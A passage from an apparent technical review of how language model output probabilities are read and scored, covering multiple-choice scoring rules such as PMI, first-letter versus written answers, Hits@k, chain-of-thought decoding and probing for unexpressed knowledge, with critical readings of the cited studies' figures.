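The token "Ken" tops the first list with a probability of 0.30, although Kennewick and Kent are the two least probable answers. Greedy decoding would therefore print "Kennewick". A filter that keeps two tokens per step keeps "Ken" and "Seattle" and removes Olympia and Tacoma, which were both more probable than either Kennewick or Kent.

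If the software could apply a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers, Kennewick's probability would fall from 0.16 to 0.12. Applying it token by token instead raises Kennewick's probability to 0.20, above Tacoma's, because the lower temperature makes the top token, "Ken", more likely.

A short token gains probability only if the model uses it to start longer words. Training texts normally contain "Seattle" as a single token, so the token "S" doesn't gain the probability of "Seattle". This gain is therefore most likely with rare names, common prefixes and stock phrases that begin many sentences.

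### Scoring answers supplied in advance

In a multiple-choice test, the possible answers are given, so the software doesn't have to search for paths. It can write each option after the question and read off the probabilities of its tokens. It then needs a rule for comparing options of different lengths.

The simplest rule is to compare the options' total probabilities. Ding (2026), in *JET*, describes a system that does this and then rescales the totals to sum to one. Ding warns that the rescaled figures depend on the options' wording and length in tokens, and that they change when an option is added or duplicated. The rule also unfairly favors any option that is the beginning of another, unless the score includes the probability that the text ends after the option.

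Total probability tends to favour short options, because every additional token can only lower the product. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), for instance, the option "moves" was one token and "stays still" was three. A common remedy is to divide the log probability by the number of tokens. Another is to compare each option's probability with the probability it has without the question, which corrects for answers that are common everywhere. This is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

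$$\text{PMI} = \ln P(\text{option} \mid \text{question}) - \ln P(\text{option} \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The neutral prompt can be a few words such as "the answer is:". The three rules can pick three different winners, as in this invented example:

| Option | Tokens | Probability after the question | Log probability per token | Probability after the neutral prompt | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
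| Seattle | 1 | 0.40 | −0.916 | 0.020 | 3.00 |
| Olympia | 1 | 0.30 | −1.204 | 0.005 | 4.09 |
| Walla Walla | 4 | 0.03 | −0.877 | 0.001 | 3.40 |

Seattle has the highest total probability. Walla Walla has the highest average, even though it is a small city that the model rarely outputs. Its first token is improbable, but the other three are almost certain given the first, which raises the average. Olympia has the highest PMI because the question makes it 60 times as probable, compared with 20 times for Seattle.

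The average also depends on the tokeniser. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) notes that two models could give every text the same probability and still have different averages per token. If another tokeniser split Walla Walla into two tokens, Walla Walla's average would fall to −1.753, the lowest of the three. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids this and, in the example, puts Seattle back in first place.

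Researchers haven't found one rule that works best everywhere. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing models, compared four ways of scoring on 15 models and chose among them task by task. Yes-or-no questions need no length correction, since each answer is a single token. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by tokens on two common tests, but not with every training method. The best rule may vary partly because the rules fix different problems. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains that dividing by characters removes the bias towards short options, while PMI removes the bias towards options that are likely regardless of the question.

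The choice of scoring rule often changes which answer ranks first. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% of the time in one comparison and 63.4% in another. A claim that a model ranks one supplied answer above another therefore means little unless the scoring rule is given.

### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, argued that an option can lose probability to equally good answers that aren't listed, a more basic flaw in total probability than its bias towards short options. In one of their examples, the question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may well give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed, leaving so little for "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" can score higher.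 They also say that GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first if the other option is "U.S. of A."

They proposed PMI with a neutral prompt suited to the task, and tested it on 13 datasets with models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Depending on the model, it was the best method or tied for best on between 62.5% and 86.7% of the tests. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3 model, as percentages of correct answers:

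| Test | Total probability | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

PMI did worst on HellaSwag and ARC Easy. GPT-2 generated the incorrect options in HellaSwag, and many of them are strange sentences even without the question. An option's probability without the question therefore helps identify the right answer, but PMI factors it out. In ARC Easy, stock phrases seem more likely to be correct, and PMI lowers their scores too.

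To test whether competition between wordings was to blame, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions. Normally, the model has to continue "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". The flipped version starts with "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so" and measures how probable each makes "the bar closed". The test scores the same words every time, so different wordings can't compete. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the option's log probability from about −16 to about −20, making it roughly 55 times less probable. In the flipped version, "the bar closed" had a log probability of about −12 with either wording.

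The example shows that the effect exists, but the test as a whole is weaker evidence that the effect explains PMI's advantage. If competition were the main reason that total probability does badly, removing it should raise the scores. Scores rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one, and fell slightly for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. The paper suggests that the flipped sentences are less natural, which could hide some of the benefit. All three scoring rules give identical results on the flipped questions, but they have to, because the words being scored never change.

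Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, responded by working out how much damage competition could do. They added up the probabilities of all the options, a total similar to coverage. Whatever is left over is the most that other wordings could have taken. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition can't have changed the model's choice:

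$$1 - \sum_{\text{options}} P(\text{option}) < P(\text{first}) - P(\text{second})$$

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45. But in the six-token example, the tokens other than Seattle and Olympia hold 0.264, far more than the 0.073 gap between the two, and adding the contribution from "The" changed their order.

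Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions. Three of the models were versions of GPT-3 that had no instruction training or an early form of it. Listing the options in the prompt and adding one or two examples usually removed the problem. For the models trained to follow instructions, two examples reduced the share of questions on which competition could have mattered to 5% or less.

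Raising the total probability of the answer options didn't always make the models more accurate. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, showing the options without the question raised their average total probability from about 0 to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only 3 more percentage points but raised accuracy by 12 points. A high total mostly shows that the model has recognized which answers the format allows. Two of the older models did best on some tests when the options had the least probability.

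PMI generally made the strongest models less accurate, though it always helped when the prompt didn't show the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues also noted that dividing by how common an answer is penalises an answer that is right for many questions, so competition between questions for the same answer replaces competition between wordings for probability. They recommended PMI without listed options for models trained only on text prediction, and lettered options without PMI for models trained to follow instructions.

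Results on newer models also favour showing the options together. In *HEAD-QA v2*, Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) tested four models on Spanish exams for health professionals. In English translation, Llama-3.1-70B got 83.15% right when it wrote the number of its chosen option. When the researchers picked the option whose text had the highest average log probability per token, its score fell to 54.15%. The other three models lost between 12 and 25 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap partly to scoring each option separately, which prevents the model from comparing them. A low score for a supplied answer can therefore understate how well the model would do if it could choose among the options.

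### When the first letter and the written answer disagree

If the prompt labels the options A to D, each answer is a single letter, so no answer is longer than another. Testers can then read all four probabilities from one next-token distribution and take the highest as the model's choice. Many benchmarks are scored this way. The method assumes that the model would start its reply with one of those letters.

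Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.99, C has 0.004 and B has 0.003. The method records C, even if the model would go on to write "Sure, the answer is A". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) distinguishes the top letter's raw probability, here 0.004, from its share of the letters' total probability, here 0.57. Rescaling to that share makes the result look better than it is. The paper notes that neither figure measures the probability of the answer that a model finally writes after reasoning.

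Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the top letter with the written answer for six models trained to follow instructions. They shuffled the options ten times for each of 414 opinion survey questions, and trained a classifier to read the choice from the full reply. The two methods disagreed on 66.2% of the survey questions for the smallest Llama 2 model, compared with 13.3% for the largest. These were the results on MMLU:

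| Model | Disagreement | Correct by written answer | Correct by first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Comparing accuracy scores misses much of the disagreement between the two methods. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the scores differ by less than one percentage point, but the methods picked different answers to about one question in seven.

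Some of the mismatch came from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, but the first-letter method recorded a choice for each one. The prompt could also skew which letter the method picked. When the prompt contained a sample question with the answer "C", the method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly. When the prompt had no sample but included an instruction to start with a single letter, the method picked C 32.1% of the time.

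For every model except Mixtral, the written answers were also more consistent when the order of the options changed. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except for one Mistral model whose letters usually matched its text.

These models are old, and the disagreement was smaller in the larger Llama 2 models, so the figures may not hold today. But in a model of any age, if the letters have little total probability, their order is a poor guide to the written answer, and the tester should follow the openers instead.

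### The space before the letter

Even when the model starts with a letter, that letter can be either of two tokens. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D", with a space in front, is token 423. The natural next token is " D" if the prompt ends with "Answer:" and "D" if the prompt ends with a space after the colon. Researchers have used both versions, often without saying which.

*Mind the Gap* (2025), by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, compared two ways of tokenizing the space before the answer letter on 15 models. All of them did better on MMLU when the space was part of the letter's token, and the improvement was statistically significant for 13. Most gains were small, such as Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 61.47% to 63.93%. But Qwen 2.5 72B gained over 11% on HellaSwag, and on MMLU it overtook Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to become the best model in the study.

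The change also usually improved calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match the share of answers that are right. The average gap between the two fell from 7.40 to 1.74 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B, but grew from 3.91 to 4.87 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

The likely reason is that in ordinary text the space and letter after a colon form one token, " D", so a prompt that ends in a space splits them in a way that was rare in training. Two other results fit this explanation. With numbers instead of letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% with or without the trailing space, because its tokeniser always separates the space from the digit. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the difference in accuracy shrank to half a percentage point and was no longer significant.

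Adding the probabilities of "D" and " D" doesn't solve the problem, because they come from different prompts. A tester has to pick one prompt, and the study recommends the one without a final space.

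## Whether lower-ranked answers reveal knowledge the model did not express

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington state and answers "Seattle" but ranks "Olympia" second. The model may have learned that Olympia is the capital, or it may rank Olympia second just because it is one of the few well-known cities in the state. Since 2019, researchers have counted how often the right answer appears in the top-N list, made models continue from lower-ranked tokens, and compared models' outputs with their internal states.

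### The right answer among the first k

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested models with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". Their best model, BERT-large, predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides, so its lists rank words for a gap instead of next tokens, but a reader can use them the same way. Every right answer was a single token, and every model ranked the same vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. The score, precision at k, is the share of facts for which the right answer is among the k highest-ranked tokens. If a question had several right answers, the researchers removed all but the one being tested before ranking.

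BERT-large ranked the right answer first 32.3% of the time on about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, such as "capital of". The right answer was in its top ten about 60% of the time and in its top 100 about 80%. Petroni and colleagues pointed out that another program could use a right answer ranked below first as a hint.

However, a rule that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0%. The rule had an advantage because the researchers took the frequencies from the test answers, but its score still shows that a guess can be right without any knowledge of the subject. Guessing the ten most common answers would include the right one more often, so the 60% should be compared with a ten-answer baseline.

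A correct answer's high rank can also be hard to interpret. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large listed Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct, and its log probability was the same as Rome's to one decimal place. But all five are Italian cities, so the model might have listed them because the name sounds Italian. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large usually predicted the right type of answer even when the answer was wrong.

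*K-Adapter* (2020) describes a stricter version of the test that leaves out questions that are easy to answer from the names alone. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that, on facts about births and deaths, the smaller version of BERT scored 11.4% on the original test and 5.7% on the stricter one.

Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models know, because a model that missed a fact might have given it in response to a different prompt. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that trying a range of prompts significantly improved BERT's scores. But the scores also include facts that the model guessed from a name, so they are a lower bound on what a model can get right, and not necessarily on what it knows.

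### Hits@k

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to newer models that answer questions. They open with the Seattle and Olympia case and claim that models often store the right answer but fail to express it.

The questions came from DBpedia (general facts from Wikipedia), IMDB (films) and GoodReads (books). Each set was divided by how often the people or things in the questions occur, with the top 10% in the "head", followed by the "torso" and the "tail". The nine models were Llama 2 13B and 70B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 1.5B, 7B and 72B, and Mistral 7B. The instructions were to answer in as few words as possible, or with "unsure" if the model didn't know. The prompt included an example question about the capital of an invented country, with "unsure" as the answer.

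Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the k most probable tokens:

$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{\text{questions with a match among the first } k \text{ tokens}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The paper's main result is that Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% on DBpedia at k = 1 and 57.9% at k = 5. By this measure, the right answer is among the model's five highest-ranked tokens more than three times as often as it is ranked first. At k = 100, the model scored about 90% on head entities.

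Tao and colleagues also found that larger models did not always score higher. On the GoodReads head at k = 100, Llama 3 8B scored 67.8%, while Llama 3 70B scored 44.2%. They conclude that a larger model doesn't necessarily have a more comprehensive memory. They may be right, but such a large reversal within one model family is also a reason to check what the score measures.

### What counts as a hit

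A token counts as a match if it shares at least three consecutive characters with the right answer. Tao and colleagues chose this rule because many answers take several tokens.

The rule also counts many wrong answers as hits. If the right answer is Washington, "Boston" and "Houston" count as hits because they contain "ton". If the right answer is New Delhi, "New" counts even if the model would continue with "York". If the right answer is 1994 and the model has a token for "199", that token counts, as it would for any year in the 1990s.

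The paper gives no estimate of how many hits occur by chance. Suppose an unrelated token has a 1% chance of sharing three characters with the answer. If matches are independent, five such tokens include at least one hit 4.9% of the time, and 100 include at least one 63% of the time. The high scores at k = 100 could therefore come mostly from chance matches. Researchers could find the actual rate of chance hits by scoring each list against the answer to a different question of the same kind.

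The rule may also favour models with large vocabularies, because their tokens tend to be longer. Llama 2 and this version of Mistral 7B have about 32,000 tokens each, while Llama 3 and Qwen2 have well over 100,000. On the DBpedia head at k = 100, the three models with small vocabularies scored between 70.5% and 73.8%, and the other six scored between 75.3% and 92.1%. Tao and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 does better than Llama 2 because its training data is newer. That may be part of the reason, but they did not test whether longer tokens also contribute.

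They defend Hits@k by pointing out that the gap between Hits@k and accuracy appears in every domain and that the two measures rank the models differently. Neither point rules out chance matches, which would also appear in every domain and could change the ranking.

The figure of 57.9% also disagrees with the paper's own appendix. This table shows the results there for Llama 3 8B on DBpedia, along with the model's accuracy on complete answers:

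| Measure | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the greedy answer | 9.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| Accuracy with "unsure" filtered out | 13.6% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| Hits@5 | 48.3% | 42.4% | 36.9% |
| Hits@10 | 61.3% | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| Hits@50 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| Hits@100 | 90.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |

An average of 48.3%, 42.4% and 36.9% cannot be 57.9%, because all three are lower. The closest figure for k = 5 is 57.8%, for Llama 3 70B on the head, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

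The 17.2% hit rate at k = 1 is also higher than the accuracy of the greedy answer, although both depend on the top-ranked token. If both figures cover the same questions, at least two in five of those hits did not lead to a right answer. The hit rate in the appendix still rises a lot between one token and five, but the figures can't show how much of the rise comes from knowledge.

### Replacing "unsure" with an answer

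More than half of Llama 3 8B's responses on DBpedia were uninformative, most obviously when the model answered "unsure". Tao and colleagues also tested whether it could have given the right answer instead, using a method that avoids the three-character rule.

Their method removes tokens from the list if they begin with "uns", are empty, have fewer than three characters or consist only of stop words such as "the". It then adds the most probable remaining token to the prompt and lets the model continue, so it forces a continuation from only one token per question. The researchers describe the method as a tool for analysis and don't recommend it for everyday use.

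The results were much lower than Hits@5. On the DBpedia head, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. Llama 3 70B gained the most, from 11.2% to 23.0%, while Mistral 7B rose only from 16.5% to 16.7%. On the IMDB head, Llama 2 70B stayed at 25.2%.

For every 100 head questions, Llama 3 8B had a hit among its top five tokens on about 48 but completed a right answer on only about 14, even with the filter. Some of the other hits must be chance matches or fragments that lead to a different answer. In others, the right answer may have been on the list but ranked below the token the filter chose. The filter also leaves a wrong answer such as "Seattle" in place, because only uninformative tokens trigger it.

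The 48.3% therefore probably overstates how often the right answer is on the list, while the 13.6% understates it. Continuing each of the five tokens into a full answer and grading the results would give a better figure. But that figure would still depend on someone with the answer key picking the right answer out of five. A model that lists five Italian cities may include the right birthplace without having any information about which one it is.

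The filter does not need the answer key, so the extra right answers are real gains in accuracy. But the paper doesn't report how many "unsure" responses became wrong answers. If the filter covered all the uninformative responses, a rise of 3.8 percentage points means fewer than one in 13 of them became right. A user who wants to avoid false answers might reasonably prefer "unsure".

### Starting from a different first token

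A lower-ranked token can also matter because of the text that follows it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) took the ten most probable first tokens and had the model continue from each with greedy decoding. The prompt contained only the question, with no request to reason. Most of the models were trained only to predict text.

In one example, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and someone buys 16. The correct total is $64. Google's PaLM-2 Large answered "$60.00", and several lower-ranked first tokens also led to 60. The tenth-ranked first token led to "We can calculate the price of 16 glasses", followed by a calculation that gave 64.

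Counting the most frequent answer would have picked 60, so Wang and Zhou needed another way to choose among the ten. They used the difference between the probabilities of the top two tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

Here, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities at token $t$. $\Delta$ resembles the margin but uses probabilities instead of log probabilities. If a two-token answer has top probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 at the first token and 0.30 and 0.28 at the second, $\Delta$ is 0.06. For the glasses, $\Delta$ was 0.029 for "$60.00" and 0.994 for the 64 at the end of the calculation.

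Wang and Zhou compared ways of choosing on 100 school mathematics problems and on questions about whether a celebrity's birth year was odd or even:

| Way of choosing the answer | Mathematics | Odd or even year |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% | 57% |
| Most probable of the ten texts | 37% | 55% |
| Most probable per token | 51% | 57% |
| Largest $\Delta$ | 72% | 95% |

This method chooses an answer without the answer key, which Hits@k requires, so its results are much stronger evidence that the model could have done better. On the full set of mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2% for PaLM-2 Large and from 9.9% to 25.1% for Mistral 7B. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers gave only 40.6% and 12.9%, because the samples rarely began with a token that led to reasoning.

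A large $\Delta$ doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is right. After "80 − 16 =", hardly any token other than "64" is likely, but the next token would be just as predictable if an earlier step contained a mistake. In the first 100 problems, 88% of the chosen texts contained reasoning, but only 72% of the chosen answers were right, so at least 16 texts contained reasoning but ended in a wrong answer.

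The lower-ranked tokens also revealed different things in the two tasks. When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, PaLM-2 Large answered "odd", but the fourth-ranked first token led to "1964, an even year". This is evidence of unexpressed knowledge, because the model had stored the birth year but didn't use it in its preferred answer. In the glasses task, the model probably had no stored answer. The lower-ranked opening led it to write out a calculation that produced the 64, which is evidence of an unused ability.

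Asking a model to reason can reveal the same ability. When prompted to reason step by step, PaLM-2 Large scored 75.1% from a single greedy answer, compared with 63.2% from ten openings. Mistral 7B did better with the ten openings, scoring 25.1% compared with 17.5% with the reasoning prompt.

The gains were smaller on harder problems. When the model had to track a coin through two possible flips, its accuracy rose from 70% to 94%, but with four possible flips, it rose only from 48% to 55%. Wang and Zhou found that the models could write correct reasoning for problems with one or two steps and began to struggle at three.

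Post-training also reduced the benefit. A version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions improved from 31.2% to 38.2% on the mathematics problems, about half the gain of the version without this training. Looking further down the list also made less difference for such models. This fits the earlier result for the post-trained Gemma 4 31B, whose accuracy hardly depended on the first token.

Later work has reused the method. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025) adapts it to programming and applies it when the model is uncertain about the code. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the different openings and the gap between the top two tokens in post-training.

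In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) re-ran the original method on other models. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the mathematics problems from 17.9% to 36.3%. When the same model judged whether sentences about sports were plausible, it scored 51.6% with greedy decoding and 51.0% with the method.

Luo and colleagues also found that the first few tokens on the list often lead to the same mistake. One question asked what three historical wars had in common. The top three tokens led to answers about diplomatic initiatives, the fifth to treaty formation, and only the eighth to "historical wars". Luo and colleagues therefore try the tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, where each rank is the sum of the previous two. The tenth token they try is ranked 89th, far beyond the 20 tokens that hosted services return.

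Lower-ranked openings don't always lead to better answers. In another example, the first three openings gave acceptable answers, but the fifth and eighth gave wrong ones. With the modified method, Llama 3.1 8B reached 41.7% on the mathematics problems, but Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B did worse than with the original method.

Their method also handles free-form answers, which the original method could not easily compare. It groups answers with similar meanings and adds up the confidence within each group. On questions about short passages, this raised the share of Gemma 7B's responses that contained the right answer from 42.8% to 54.6%.

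### Answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

All the methods so far depend on the right answer appearing somewhere in the model's output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can hold information about an answer it almost never produces. They used instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers asked each model about 1,700 questions on who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question normally has just one. This reduces the problem that common answers caused in the test by Petroni and colleagues.

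For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and had a larger model mark them. Human checks found its marking to be over 99% accurate. Requiring an exact match with the answer key would have marked at least 60% of the right answers wrong, because many were worded differently.

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they compare every right answer with every wrong one:

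$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

$K$ is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of the answer, or from its internal state, the numbers it computes while processing the text. The internal score comes from a trained linear classifier, which multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds the results to estimate whether an answer is right.

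One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these results:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
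| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By probability, Volvo outranks three wrong answers and Volvo Buses outranks none, so $K$ is 3/8. By the classifier's score, both outrank all four, so $K$ is 1.

The classifier beat every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average $K$ was 40% higher than the best output-based score's (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best output-based score came from asking the model to judge each answer, so even the model's output contained more information about the answers than their probabilities showed.

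In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. The researchers then added the right answer to the candidates. In 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when the researchers counted only cases where no sample was right in any wording and the answer in the key had a probability below 0.01.

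An answer with a probability of 0.003 would usually appear at least once in 1,000 samples, so most of these answers were probably less likely than that.

The experiment also shows how often a right answer can appear without the model being able to pick it out. On average, greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right, and choosing the sample with the highest classifier score got 23.7%. At least one of the 1,000 samples was right for 44.3%. The remaining 20.6% of questions may include facts that the classifier failed to detect, but Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed some of these answers. If so, a right answer among 1,000 samples is weak evidence of knowledge, much like a right answer in a list of 100 tokens.

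### Whether the classifier measures the model's knowledge

A classifier trained on right and wrong answers might learn the facts from its training data, in which case its success would not be evidence of what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by removing training questions that overlapped with the test. They trained on 500 questions of each kind, and training on half as many gave nearly the same result. The classifier is very unlikely to have learned who wrote a particular book from questions that did not include that book.

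The classifier might also have learned to recognise something other than correctness. An earlier method pairs right answers with invented wrong ones, and a classifier could tell the two apart by how probable they are. Gekhman and colleagues instead used wrong answers the model had produced. They also trained only on questions the model had answered correctly, so that the classifier would learn to distinguish right and wrong answers to the same question rather than easy and hard questions.

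In the classifier's training data, every right answer came from greedy decoding and every wrong one came from sampling at a temperature of 2, so the classifier could have learned to prefer answers that look like greedy ones. But that preference should lower the score of an answer that the model never produces, so it probably doesn't explain the 9%.

A more serious concern is that, in those cases, the right answer was the only candidate that came from a database instead of the model. It might therefore differ in form from the samples, for example by giving a fuller name. Researchers could test this by adding a wrong answer from the same database and counting how often the classifier ranks it first. Chance alone can't explain the 9%, at least if there are many candidates. With 100 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first about 1% of the time.

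The 40% figure is less certain than the effect itself. The study defines knowledge as hidden only if an internal score beats every possible score based on the output, but the researchers tested only three such scores. Only the classifier had training examples. Better prompts for judging answers, or some training for the output scores, might narrow the gap. The experiment also used only one wording of each question. It tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in much larger models is unknown.

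Whether the classifier's result shows that the model knows an answer also depends on what "know" means. The classifier reads the model's internal state after the model has processed both the question and the proposed answer, so it tests something like recognition, while a top-N list tests recall. People often recognise a name they could not have come up with, and Gekhman and colleagues compare their result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. But a person who recognises a name can usually say so, whereas a classifier can find information that the model never uses in any answer. Finding that information is enough to show knowledge when knowledge is defined as ranking, but not when the definition requires the model to be able to use the information.

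Even on the stricter definition, a model can know an answer that is missing from a list. It may give the answer when the question is worded differently, judge it correct when someone else proposes it, or reach it after writing out some steps.

The 1,000-sample experiment supports this conclusion less directly because it used whole answers instead of lists of first tokens. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the samples, but it begins with "Volvo", which had a probability of 0.012 and could easily have been on a top-20 list. Other answers that never appeared may also have had a first token on the list because they share it with a more common name. If the first token is also missing, the model is unlikely to begin its reply that way after that prompt, but it may still have the fact stored.

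## What the probability of an alternative measures

In the six-token example, the model gives "Olympia" a probability of 0.331. That number could estimate how often people write "Olympia" in that position, how good an answer "Olympia" would be, or how likely Olympia is to be the capital. These quantities can differ a lot, and a model's training and prompt affect which one its probabilities resemble.

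### Three targets for one question

Wagner and Abend explain the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands on heads 60% of the time, and a model has to continue a text about one toss with either "heads" or "tails".

If the aim is to match how people write, the probability of "heads" should equal the share of texts that continue that way, which may well be more than 60%. Wagner and Abend cite Gupta and colleagues (2025), who found that models favour heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair, because heads is more common in the training data.

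If the aim is to predict a toss correctly, the model should always answer "heads", which is right 60% of the time. Answering "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

If the aim is to describe the coin, the probability of heads is simply 0.60. With an invented figure for the texts, the three targets are:

| Target | Heads | Tails |
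|---|---|---|
| How people continue the text | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Best prediction | 1 | 0 |
| The coin itself | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A model could therefore have learned the coin's bias exactly and still give "tails" a probability of zero.

The wording of the prompt can change what the probabilities should match. After the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", the probabilities of "is" and "are" should match how often each word follows that fragment in text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is more common, the best answer is always "are". Hu and Levy (2023) compared models on these two kinds of prompt and treated differences between the results as a weakness of the models. Wagner and Abend argue that the two distributions should differ.

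What people write most often can also differ from the facts. Wagner and Abend mention a finding that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely bother to say that a banana is yellow. Similarly, Seattle might rank high among the answers for Washington State's capital just because people write about it more than about Olympia.

Whether Olympia is the capital is a fixed fact with no randomness to describe, so the third target has to mean the chance that the answer is right, given what the model has learned. Neither predicting text nor picking the best response is directly meant to estimate this chance, though many readers assume that a top-N list shows it. Wagner and Abend conclude that asking the model to write out its probabilities is the only method with the right aim, but they add that the results depend heavily on the quality of the model.

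### How post-training concentrates the probabilities

The first phase of training teaches a model to match text, so its probabilities start closest to the first target. Post-training then moves them towards the second. In post-training, developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They often then use reward training, in which another model scores answers and high-scoring ones are made more probable.

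Wagner and Abend point out that the average reward is highest when the single best response has all the probability. In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier distribution. With the usual penalty, the ideal result has a simple form. If $p_0(y)$ is the earlier probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then

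$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,\exp(r(y')/\beta)}$$

Suppose each token in the Washington example is a complete response and Olympia's reward is 2 points higher than every other response's. With $\beta = 1$, Olympia rises from 0.331 to 0.785 and Seattle falls from 0.405 to 0.130. With $\beta = 0.25$, Olympia gets 0.999 and Seattle 0.0004. The margin between Olympia and Seattle now depends mostly on the reward and the penalty, which the developer chose. But Seattle and Tacoma have the same reward, so Seattle remains 7.4 times as probable as Tacoma. At least in this ideal case, which real training only approximates, the ranking below the preferred answer can preserve information from before post-training, even when all the probabilities below it are tiny.

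Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how far post-training narrows the choice. Their measure, the branching factor, converts entropy into an effective number of options per token:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

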